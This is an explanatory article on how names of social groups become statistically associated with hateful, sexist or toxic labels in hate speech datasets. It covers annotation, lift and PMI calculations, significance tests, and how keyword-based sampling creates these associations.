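# Identity terms as proxies for hateful and sexist labels in hate speech datasets

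## Hate speech datasets and how a group's name can stand in for a label

A hate speech dataset is a collection of texts, mostly internet posts and comments, each labeled, for example, as "hateful", "sexist", "toxic" or "neutral". Researchers and companies use these datasets to train classifiers, programs that assign the same labels to new text, and websites use the classifiers to help moderate what their users write. In many of these datasets, the names of social groups ("Muslim", "gay", "women") appear far more often in texts labeled hateful or sexist than in the rest. A classifier trained on them can learn to treat the name itself as evidence of hate, and then it flags harmless sentences that mention the group.

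### How a hate speech detector is made

Most detectors are trained by supervised learning, in which a program receives labeled examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes the work as a pipeline. Someone samples texts from a social network, often by keyword. Annotators label the texts according to written guidelines. Software converts each text into numbers, and a model learns to map those numbers to the labels.

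To build one widely used dataset, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues recorded 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream between 30 March and 9 April 2017 (*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, 2018). They removed spam, non-English tweets, retweets that added nothing and tweets with hardly any text, then drew 80,000 for labelling. Workers on CrowdFlower, a platform for small paid tasks, made five judgments of each tweet. At least four of the five agreed on about 56% of the tweets. For about 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes.

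A label is often the result of a vote among annotators. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority to settle disagreements between annotators and 27 used additional annotators. The final dataset usually doesn't show the disagreement, so the model trains on a single label.

Before training a model, the developer sets part of the data aside. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers using a common split of 80% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for a final test. The final test uses held-out data, meaning texts not used in training, and the model's score on them is supposed to indicate how well it will do on new text. One common score is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly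 chosen harmless one. A perfect model reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. If "woman" is associated with the sexist label in the training texts, it will be in the held-out texts too, and a model that relies on the word will score well. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, concluded that for this reason nobody can measure gender bias on the original test set, and they built a separate one.

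### What the labels mean

"Hateful", "sexist", "toxic" and "abusive" overlap in ordinary speech, and dataset builders distinguish them in different ways. The clearest difference is whether a label applies only to text that targets a group.

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Protected groups are those defined by race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and similar attributes. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a paper on how to write such definitions, treats the link between the negativity and the target's group membership as the defining feature. Saying "You make me sick" to one person for reasons unrelated to a group is abuse but not hate speech.

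A comment can be toxic or abusive without targeting a group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, asked whether a comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. Founta and colleagues told their annotators that "abusive" meant strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity and debases someone or something or shows intense emotion. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes abusive language as having a strong element of intention and "offensive" language as broader, with hate speech falling under both.

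Sexism is the hardest of these to define. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) start from the dictionary definition, which is prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination on the basis of sex, typically against women, but note that no comprehensive and agreed definition exists. Psychologists distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women are pure and need protection. A message can also be sexist in its phrasing without expressing any opinion about women, as when someone calls a stranger a gendered slur. A 2023 competition on sexism detection used a looser definition. The task was to flag any abuse or negative sentiment towards women based on their gender, according to *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), one of the entries.

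Annotators struggle with these distinctions even when they are given definitions. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels and a trial of 300 tweets. They then gave each of the 88 tweets that the first workers had found inappropriate to between 10 and about 20 people. In most cases the workers could not agree on one label, and they constantly confused "offensive" with "abusive". The researchers merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one category, and dropped "cyberbullying" because it involves repetition by definition and so does not show in a single tweet. They kept "hateful" as a separate label, partly because its definition specifies the groups it concerns.

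The differences between datasets are larger. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared six of them. One, by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, has eleven criteria for hate speech. These include criticizing a minority without a well-founded argument and having an offensive screen name, though the screen name counts only when the tweet is ambiguous and on a relevant topic. Another, by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, separates hate speech from language that is merely offensive. Fortuna and colleagues represented each category by the average of its texts' word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together). The "sexism" category in Waseem and Hovy's tweets was closer to "toxic" comments from Wikipedia than to the "misogynous" tweets in a third dataset. They judged most of the public datasets incompatible with one another.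 Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 71 borrow an earlier definition of their terms and 23 report none.

If a definition of hate speech requires a group as the target, group names will be more common in hateful texts than in neutral ones, even when every label is correct. People who attack Muslims, for example, tend to write "Muslims". The definition of toxicity does not require a group, so the excess of group names in toxic comments reflects whom people were rude about and which of their comments were collected.

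### Two errors, and the terms for describing them

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, worked on a classifier trained with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". The team traced the error to the training data, where "gay" was several times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall. The usual test would not have revealed the problem, since their baseline model had an average AUC of 0.960 on held-out comments. Jigsaw later offered toxicity scores to the public through Perspective API, which will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

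Park and colleagues reported the other error. A classifier trained on an existing dataset of sexist tweets labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist, and they thought the word "woman" was probably responsible. This case is a little less clear than Dixon's, because "good woman" could be condescending in some conversations, and some taxonomies of sexism, including the one in *Explaining Matters* (2025), have a category for backhanded gendered compliments. But the sentence alone contains no sign of condescension, and Park and colleagues list "good" among the inoffensive adjectives in their tests.

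"Gay" and "woman" are identity terms, words or phrases that name a social group and are not themselves slurs. In both errors, the term appears to have acted as a proxy, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the label's meaning. Hate speech has to target a group, and merely mentioning one is not enough. Röttger and colleagues illustrate this with two test sentences, "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", which contain the same identity term but have opposite labels.

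Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the task. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) gives the example "Pakistan is a country with beautiful mountains". A program that picks out place names should connect "Pakistan" with the label "location", because the word names a place. If a hate speech detector connects "Pakistan" with "hateful", that connection reflects only its training texts, because the word doesn't make a sentence hateful.

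A correlation like this, which holds in one dataset but does not follow from the label's definition, is called a spurious association. It need not involve a social group. In the same authors' Twitter data, one account name occurred in 17 tweets, 13 of them hateful. Their classifier gave a harmless tweet mentioning that account a hate probability of 0.80. The correlation was real in that dataset, but there is no reason to expect it in later tweets.

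### Hate, stereotypes and word counts

In this field, "bias against a group" can mean three things, which have different remedies. The first is hate that targets the group, which is what a detector is meant to find. The second is a stereotype that people hold, such as the idea that women need protection, which may show up in what they write or in how they label other people's writing. The third is a word-label association, a statistical pattern in a collection of texts.

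A group's name can become associated with the toxic label even when the annotators aren't prejudiced. Suppose they label every comment correctly, but the comments they receive include many insults aimed at gay people and few ordinary remarks by or about them. The word "gay" will then appear mostly in comments labeled toxic. This pattern partly reflects real hostility, since people wrote the insults, but it doesn't show that the annotators dislike gay people or that most mentions of gay people in general are hostile.

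The vocabulary makes this confusion easy. Badjatiya and colleagues note that in social psychology a stereotype is an over-generalised belief about a category of people. For hate speech detection, they define stereotypical bias as "an over-generalized belief about a word being Hateful or Neutral". Their definition replaces the category of people with a word, and a trait such as laziness with a label. "Belief" is also figurative when applied to a classifier, which has only numerical weights.

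Their definition is broader than the everyday notion. It covers "girls" and "blacks", but also first names. Their classifier gave "kat is a woman" a hate probability of 0.63 and "alice is a woman" 0.23. The definition also covers the word "dirty", which led the classifier to give "my house is dirty" a hate probability of 0.86, and words with an unwarranted tie to the neutral label. In the literature on datasets, *stereotype bias* means an over-general association between a word or phrase and a label, in the data or in a model. Finding it is not by itself evidence that anyone holds a stereotype.

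### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. It makes a false positive when it flags a harmless text, and a false negative when it passes a harmful one. Researchers usually report each as a rate:

- false positive rate (FPR) = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts
- false negative rate (FNR) = harmful texts missed ÷ all harmful texts

Most classifiers score each text between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the classifier sets the threshold at which a text counts as hateful. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless texts. Products differ greatly in this tradeoff. In late 2020 and early 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services on 3,728 short sentences. Perspective missed 10.5% of the hateful sentences and flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones, while Two Hat's SiftNinja missed 91.0% of the hateful sentences and flagged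 13.4% of the harmless ones. The researchers wrote the harmless sentences to resemble hateful ones, so neither service would do this badly on ordinary traffic.

A model's overall false positive rate can also hide errors concentrated on one identity term. "Gay" occurred in about 0.5% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' data. At that frequency, their test set of 31,866 comments would contain about 160 with the word. A model could flag every harmless comment among those 160, and its overall false positive rate would barely change.

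False positives tied to identity terms silence members of the named group, people who discuss it and people who defend it, all of whom have reason to use the terms, while false negatives leave people under attack without protection. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and several mentioned that systems flag counter speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the same tests to ten more languages, describes both harms, with some users unprotected from hate and others restricted in their freedom of expression. The same community can suffer both, since the groups that attract the most abuse are also the ones whose names a classifier is most likely to have seen in abusive texts.

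### Bias in a model and unfairness in its use

The damage a false positive does depends on what happens to the flagged text, so Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from unfairness. They observe that every classifier has an intended bias; a toxicity model, for example, is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores. *Unintended bias* is a property of the model that its makers did not want. They use *unfairness* for a possible harm to society when people use the model, in particular when it leads to different treatment of different individuals.

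Dixon and colleagues say a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Earlier work on fairness had asked whether a model performs better for some demographic groups than for others. Dixon and colleagues did not know who had written the comments, so they narrowed the question to comments about different groups, and then to comments containing particular identity terms. Their definition lets them measure bias from text alone, but it concerns the words in a comment, and a person who writes "gay" may or may not be gay.

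To show how bias differs from unfairness, they imagine a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold, whether or not it is toxic, and place it in three moderation workflows. If a website automatically removes everything above the threshold, the model makes it harder to discuss topics where the word comes up naturally, which is unfair to people who want to discuss them. If staff review all comments before publication, in order of score, comments with "gay" are reviewed early and may be published early, so any unfairness falls on the other commenters, who must wait longer. If staff use the scores to group comments for review but publish the whole batch at once, the bias may not harm commenters at all, at least if reviewers judge each comment themselves rather than defer to its score.

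## Counting how often phrases occur under each label

The simplest way to show that a group's name is associated with a label is to count how often the name occurs under each label. Dixon and colleagues traced their classifier's error on "I am a gay man" this way. Anyone with a copy of the labeled dataset can do the count without training a model.

### From counts to lift and PMI

The researcher first decides which phrases to count. Dixon and colleagues used a fixed, hand-compiled list of 51 common identity terms. Such a list misses any term its makers didn't think of. Researchers can instead count every word in the dataset, or every n-gram (a run of n consecutive words), which turns up unexpected words, though many of them have nothing to do with social groups.

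The next step is to count, for each label, the texts that contain each phrase. It is safer to count a text only once per phrase, because otherwise a single text that repeats "gay" a hundred times can change the result.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives a full set of counts for about 405,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The counts cover any reference to an identity rather than a single phrase, but the arithmetic is the same. The top row contains comments that at least one annotator thought mentioned an identity.

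| | Toxic | Not toxic | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 226,234 |
| Does not | 12,202 | 166,694 | 178,896 |
| All | 46,035 | 359,095 | 405,130 |

Two different percentages come out of the top left cell, and they are easy to confuse:

- P(phrase | label) = texts with both ÷ all texts with the label = 33,833 ÷ 46,035 = 73.5%
- P(label | phrase) = texts with both ÷ all texts with the phrase = 33,833 ÷ 226,234 = 15.0%

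The class-conditional frequency of a phrase, P(phrase | label), is the share of comments with a given label that contain the phrase. Nearly three quarters of the toxic comments refer to an identity, but 85% of the comments that refer to an identity are not toxic.

Neither percentage means much without a baseline. In this dataset 55.8% of all comments refer to an identity, and 11.4% of all comments are toxic. Lift is the ratio of either percentage to its baseline:

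lift = P(phrase | label) ÷ P(phrase) = P(label | phrase) ÷ P(label)

Both versions give 1.32 here. They always agree, because each equals the share of texts with both the phrase and the label, divided by P(phrase) × P(label). A lift of 1 means the phrase and the label are statistically independent.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the lift. With base 2, a lift of 2 gives a PMI of 1, a lift of 1 gives 0, and a lift of one half gives −1. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the phrases, so PMI and lift rank them the same way. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that P(label | phrase) also gives the same ranking, because P(label) is the same for every phrase.

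### "Gay", "Muslim" and "atheist" on Wikipedia

Dixon and colleagues published how often 13 of their terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. They did not publish P(toxic | term), but Bayes' rule gives it as the term's lift (its frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in all comments) times the share of all comments that are toxic. That share was 9.6% in their test set, and this calculation assumes that it was about the same in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, a lift of 6, so about 58% of comments containing "gay" would be toxic (6 × 9.6%).

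| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Lift | Implied share toxic | Approximate comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 58% | 640 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 48% | 80 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 38% | 260 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 | 24% | 50 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 19% | 130 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 | 19% | 25 |
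| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 12% | 900 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 | 12% | 100 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 11% | 770 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 | 10% | 65 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 | 9% | 130 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 | 6% | 40 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 3% | 40 |

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Comments containing "Muslim" were toxic at twice the usual rate, though about four in five were not toxic, and comments containing "atheist" were slightly less toxic than average. The association with toxicity therefore varies widely across identity terms, even among terms for sexual orientation.

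"Gay" is also a poor cue for toxicity. A moderator who deleted every comment containing the word would remove only 3% of the toxic comments, and about 42% of the deleted comments would not be toxic.

The published figures are rounded, most of them apparently to one significant digit, which makes the smaller lifts uncertain. For "Muslim", the 0.20% could be between 0.15% and 0.25%, and the 0.10% between 0.095% and 0.15%, so the true lift is between 1 and 2.6. The lift for "gay" is at least about 4.5 even after allowing for rounding. The figure for "bisexual", at the bottom of the table, is based on roughly one toxic comment.

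### Why lifts from different datasets don't compare

In *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of table for 34,220 tweets that another team at their company, PwC, had used to train a hate speech classifier. "Gay" appeared in 0.386% of the hateful tweets and 0.298% of all tweets, a lift of only 1.3.

The percentages in the table imply that about 66% of these tweets were labeled hateful, as were about 87 of the 102 tweets containing "gay" (85%, against 58% on Wikipedia). The lift is still much smaller than on Wikipedia because P(label | phrase) can't exceed 1, so the lift can't exceed 1 ÷ P(label). That limit is about 1.5 for these tweets and about 10 for the Wikipedia comments.

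Dataset builders often choose the share of hateful texts, which limits how high a phrase's lift can be. Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026), in *MISO-BR*, chose 448 misogynistic Brazilian Portuguese posts and 448 others, so no word in their corpus can have a lift above 2. They warn against using any statistic from the corpus to estimate how common misogyny is on X. The same warning applies to P(label | phrase). For example, the 85% hateful rate for "gay" comes from 102 tweets in a dataset where most tweets were hateful.

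Dividing P(phrase | hateful) by P(phrase | not hateful) avoids the ceiling, since this ratio doesn't depend on how many texts of each kind the dataset has. For "gay" the ratio is 3.0 in the tweets and roughly 13 on Wikipedia. By this measure the association is much stronger on Wikipedia, even though a larger share of the texts containing "gay" were labeled hateful in the tweets than on Wikipedia.

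Singh and colleagues also counted references to gender and religion more broadly. They identified references to gender using a list of words such as pronouns and professions, and references to religion using software that recognizes names of nationalities, religions and political groups.

| Reference to | Hateful tweets | Other tweets | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.28% | 11.53% | 12.02% |
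| Men | 11.51% | 17.37% | 13.52% |
| Islam | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Christianity | 0.07% | 0.24% | 0.13% |

They concluded that the data showed some bias for Islam, because hateful tweets mentioned it more often than Christianity (0.10% against 0.07%). But Islam was rarer in hateful tweets than in the others, so its lift is below 1. It would be fairer to say that mentions of both religions were associated with the non-hateful label, Christianity more strongly. The counts are also tiny, at around 40 tweets for each religion. Mentions of women were almost equally common under both labels, and most of the gender contrast comes from mentions of men, which were more common in the harmless tweets.

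### Rare phrases and how to handle them

Of the individual terms that Singh and colleagues counted, "feminist", "islam" and "heterosexual" have the highest P(hateful | term), all at 100%, but "feminist" occurred in five tweets and the other two in one each. PMI would rank all three above "gay", which occurred in 102 tweets, 87 of them hateful. The problem is general, and Gardner and colleagues note that a strict PMI ranking returns words that appear only once in a dataset. Researchers deal with this in several ways, each of which favors different words.

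The easiest remedy is to ignore phrases below some minimum frequency. *AmbiFC* (2021), a study of fact-checking data, kept only bigrams with more than 50 occurrences. *CKBP v2* (2023), which used a dataset of commonsense statements, kept only words with at least 20. The cutoff is arbitrary, and above it a phrase with 60 occurrences counts as much as one with 60,000.

Badjatiya and colleagues combined a cutoff with a ranking that they call "skewed occurrence across classes". They wanted an automatic method because hand-made lists of terms don't scale. Their procedure has three steps:

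1. Keep the words whose total frequency exceeds a chosen threshold.
2. Of these, keep the words that occur in more hateful texts than neutral ones.
3. Sort by the number of texts containing the word, then by the share of those texts that are hateful.

The step that compares hateful with neutral texts uses raw counts, so its strictness depends on the share of hateful texts in the dataset. When about a tenth of the texts are toxic, as on Wikipedia, a word needs a lift above 5 to pass. "Muslim", at about 19% toxic, never enters the ranking. In the Twitter data, hateful and offensive tweets are merged into one category that makes up the majority, so a word with no association with that category can pass. The sorting rule also favors common words. Taken literally, it uses the hateful share only to break ties between words that occur in exactly the same number of texts.

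The Twitter list begins with "lol", "yo", "my", "ya" and "girl", and the Wikipedia list with "get", "youre", "nerd" and "mom". "Girl" and "mom" are the closest to identity terms in either list. Badjatiya and colleagues regard the surprising words as a reason to prefer automatic detection, and a classifier may well give too much weight to "lol". But the ranking is a poor substitute for a list of identity terms when the aim is to find associations with social groups.

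Another remedy is smoothing, which adds imaginary observations so that a handful of real ones can't produce an extreme result. Suppose every term in Singh and colleagues' tweets had occurred in ten more tweets, with the dataset's overall mix of labels. P(hateful | term) would fall from 100% to 69% for "islam" and 77% for "feminist", but only from 85% to 84% for "gay". The highest-ranked term would be "queer", at 87%, with about 50 hateful tweets out of 55 before the additions.

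*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) describes a more refined version, the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior. This method compares a term's odds of appearing in toxic and non-toxic tweets, after adding imaginary observations in proportion to how common the term normally is, and then accounts for the variance of the estimate. The researchers chose it because it works for both very rare and very common words. Profanities probably top such a list in every country, so the researchers added a step to find terms specific to one place.

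**Local mutual information.** Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, were looking for phrases that give away whether a claim is true. They used a measure that multiplies PMI by the share of the data in which the phrase and the label occur together:

LMI = P(phrase, label) × log [P(label | phrase) ÷ P(label)]

Their top bigram for refuted claims was "did not". It ranked ahead of "yet to" because it was more common, although "yet to" was the more reliable sign of a refuted claim (90% against 83%). In the Wikipedia table, LMI would rank "white" (lift 1.3) above "Muslim" (lift 2) because "white" is seven times as frequent.

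This preference for common phrases can be too strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found phrases such as "in a" and "on the" among the top bigrams for contradictions in a dataset of sentence pairs. To correct this, the paper used the logarithm of the frequency, which brought phrases such as "nobody is" to the top.

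**A significance test.** Gardner and colleagues asked whether a phrase's association is larger than chance would produce, given how often the phrase occurs. Their statistic is

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

where p is the observed P(label | phrase), p₀ is the value expected if there were no association, and n is the number of times the phrase occurs. "Muslim" and "transgender" have the same lift of 2 in the rounded Wikipedia figures. With about 130 comments, "Muslim" gets a z of 3.7, and with about 25, "transgender" gets 1.6. "Gay" gets about 41.

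A researcher who tests thousands of words will find some large values by luck, so Gardner and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of words tested. They tested 28,000 words at a 1% error rate, which sets the threshold at a z of about 5. For a list of 51 terms, the threshold drops to about 3.5. "Muslim" therefore barely meets the threshold when tested as one of 51 terms chosen in advance, but doesn't meet it when tested as part of a full vocabulary.

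The right value of p₀ depends on how common each label is. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one third for a dataset whose three labels were equally common. If a researcher set p₀ to one half for Wikipedia's comments, almost every word would seem strongly tied to the non-toxic label. *CKBP v2* instead sets p₀ to the label's share of the dataset, which suits unbalanced labels.

The formula also relies on an approximation that holds only when n is large. A word that occurs in a single Wikipedia comment, a toxic one, gets a z of 3.1, higher than the 2.8 for "white", which occurs in 900. The test therefore still needs a minimum count. Very common words can also get a high z from slight deviations. Gardner and colleagues' top words for one label were "for" and "to". They defend including such words because models use them. On average, words with high z shifted a model's predictions by 2 to 15 percentage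 points more than words with low z did.

### Phrases longer than one word

All of these statistics work for phrases as well as single words. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) applied one of them to both in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*. They labeled sentences from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and scored each term (a word or phrase) by its PMI with the hateful label minus its PMI with the other label. This difference is the logarithm of P(term | hateful) ÷ P(term | not hateful), so it doesn't depend on the share of sentences labeled hateful.

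Most of the top 15 words for the hateful label were insults such as "scum" and "filthy", but the list also included "homosexuals" and "homosexual". "Homosexuals" scored 5.31. If the score is a base-2 logarithm, the word was about 40 times as frequent in hateful sentences as in the rest. Seven words, including "homosexual", tied at exactly 5.05, which is a sign of small counts. Two other identity terms, "german" and "french", were among the 15 words most associated with the non-hateful label, so even on a white nationalist forum, some group names appear more often in non-hateful sentences.

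"White guilt" was one of the bigrams most associated with the hateful label, while "white power" and "white nationalism" were among the least. The forum's members used the latter two to describe their own politics, often in sentences that attacked nobody. A count for "white" alone combines these uses and hides the difference. The labels can also differ greatly from a judgment about a text's politics, since few people outside the forum would call "white power" a harmless phrase.

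*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for the features behind a classifier's errors on about 25,000 tweets. With known hate words excluded, "white" and "trash" ranked near the top. PMI and Gardner and colleagues' test also ranked "trash" highly. If the tweets contain the insult "white trash", part of the association between "white" and the label comes from a phrase that is abusive as a whole.

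Longer phrases are more precise but rarer, so small counts become a bigger problem with every added word. Stormfront's 1,119 hateful sentences contain 4,148 different words, and most possible pairs of those words never occur. Badjatiya and colleagues note that their method extends to n-grams, but they used single words because longer phrases need much more computation.

### Words with more than one meaning

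"Black" can describe a person or a car. A search for the word counts both uses, and those that don't refer to people lower its apparent association with hate. This may partly explain why "black" and "white" have lifts close to 1 on Wikipedia, while "gay", which now rarely refers to anything but sexual orientation, has a lift of 6.

Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, built a lexicon that records such double meanings, with 1,419 English identity terms and their many variants. They then tested several ways of finding references to identity in Civil Comments, where human annotators had already marked them. Searching for the exact words worked nearly as well as the best method, a model trained for the purpose. Their F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and misses, were 91.1% and 91.9%. Filters meant to discard uses such as "black car" lowered performance because they also discarded real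 references to people. Performance tended to be worst for race, nationality and ethnicity.

For most identity terms, then, ambiguity is a smaller problem than it seems, and a crude filter can do more harm than good. But an average across the whole lexicon is weak evidence about "black" and "white". The obvious way to check those two terms is to read a sample of the texts that match them.

Word lists have other faults. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) reviews lists that researchers use to find social groups in text. Many were short or covered only some groups. Some included words that don't clearly name a group, such as "nurse" for women, and one paired "cow" with "bull" as gender terms. Singh and colleagues' list of male words, which they used in a separate test of word vectors, includes "god", "host" and "governor", so a count using this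 list would include "oh my god" as a reference to men.

The way software matches words can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a dataset. In Singh and colleagues' data, only one tweet contained the listed term "islam", and it was hateful. Their recognition software found about 40 references to the religion, which as a group leaned towards the non-hateful label.

### Text length and context

A longer text is more likely to contain any given word. On Stormfront, hateful sentences averaged 20.4 words and other sentences 15.2, so a word unrelated to hate would appear in up to a third more of the hateful sentences. On Wikipedia, toxic comments tend to be shorter, so the lifts in Dixon and colleagues' table probably understate the association. To correct for length, a researcher can compare texts of similar length, as Dixon and colleagues did when they later added harmless examples to their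 data.

Counting also discards the context around a phrase. "I hate gay people", "I don't hate gay people" and a reply that quotes the first sentence to condemn it each add one to the count for "gay". If the annotators labeled all three correctly, only the first is counted as toxic, and the counts are accurate. But they don't show why the other two are harmless, which a classifier needs to learn.

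Some of the relevant context is outside the labelled sentence. De Gibert and colleagues let their annotators look at earlier posts in a conversation and recorded when they did. The annotators needed these posts for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8.0% of the others. The researchers gave a separate label to 168 sentences that were hateful only in combination, and left them out of the word scores.

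### Is the group attacked often, or is the word a bad cue?

A figure like 58% for "gay" can come from many attacks on gay people or from few ordinary remarks about them, and the count doesn't distinguish the two.

Counting texts by the group they are about, instead of by the words they contain, still doesn't show why texts about some groups are labelled toxic more often. In the dataset from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), people marked the target group of each text, and 75% of the texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans and 47% overall. Target labels should avoid counting a phrase like "black cars" as a reference to Black people, but the gap could still come from more hostility towards Black people or from the choice of texts.

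Researchers also disagree about which associations are spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, because negation, metaphor or sarcasm can always reverse its effect. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that it tends to appear in positive reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews may as well use it. But a system that relies on it has learned how often reviewers use a word rather than how to understand what they wrote.

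Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, count slurs, swear words and words such as "kill" as authentic signs of hate, because these should remain informative in new data. They treat terms such as "muslim", "gay" and "women" as spurious, along with unrelated words such as "people" and "kids". PMI can't make this distinction, since slurs and group names both score high, so two annotators sorted the 200 top-ranked words and word fragments by hand, using example posts to help them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion. Much of the disagreement was over fragments, because the software splits words like "homophobia" into pieces that are hard to judge alone.

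Ramponi and Tonelli's position is more practical for hate speech. A slur is real evidence of hate speech, even if someone may be quoting it. No natural sample of hate speech could meet Gardner and colleagues' strict standard, since even correctly labeled hate speech tends to name its targets. A significant z therefore shows that a phrase is associated with a label, but not whether anyone made a mistake.

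A count also doesn't show whether a classifier uses the association. If most toxic comments with "gay" also contain an obvious insult, a model might rely on the insult and ignore "gay". Testing this requires changing the input and checking whether the output changes. *UNMASK* (2026) did this for ten patterns in Civil Comments, including religious keywords and names of racial groups. Both classifiers it tested relied on all ten, and the effects of the religious and racial patterns were between 43 and 52 percentage points.

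Gardner and colleagues also worked out how strong an association can become through selection alone. Suppose a word occurs equally often under the hateful and harmless labels, and a person collecting texts rejects each harmless text containing the word with probability r, drawing a new text each time. Among the texts that remain, P(hateful | word) is 1 ÷ (2 − r). Rejecting half of the harmless texts with the word raises this share from 50% to 67%, and rejecting all of them raises it to 100%. Collecting more texts by the same procedure makes the estimate of 67% more precise but does not bring it back toward 50%.

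## How the collection of texts creates the association

In their calculation, Gardner and colleagues assume that someone discards harmless texts containing a particular word. Few dataset builders do this deliberately, but searching for abuse has much the same effect on the counts because it misses most of the harmless texts that mention a group.

### Why builders don't sample at random

A random sample would avoid the problem, but it contains very little abuse. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. Later random samples gave similar figures. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. Its 20,000 Kenyan tweets included 31 hateful ones. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro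 and colleagues, 2024) found 49 hateful tweets in a random sample of about 30,000 from Nigeria. At that rate, someone building a dataset with 1,000 hateful tweets would have to pay people to read over 600,000.

Most builders therefore use focused sampling, which means looking where abuse is likely. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets. Builders used keywords or hashtags for 73 of them, collected messages sent to particular accounts or posted on particular pages for 26, and collected what particular users wrote for 25. They combined several methods for 47 datasets.

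Boosted random sampling is a compromise between random and targeted selection. Founta and colleagues drew 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random and the other 12.5% from tweets that a sentiment program rated strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two dictionaries of offensive terms.

### What a search leaves out

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, collected tweets with 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism" and "arab terror". A tweet about breaking the fast during Ramadan matches neither of these two. Waseem and Hovy point out that their method also returns harmless tweets that use the same words as hateful ones, such as one saying that "banning Muslims from entering doesn't solve anything". Including such tweets helps, but this one comes from the same argument as the hateful tweets. In such data, "Muslims" appears mostly in arguments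 about terrorism and immigration, and hardly ever in the ordinary conversation that a classifier trained on the data will later have to label.

How much a search skews a dataset depends on the query. Thomas Davidson and colleagues took about 25,000 tweets that all contained a term from a hate speech lexicon. Founta and colleagues report that only 6% of these tweets were hateful, while 77% were offensive but not hateful.

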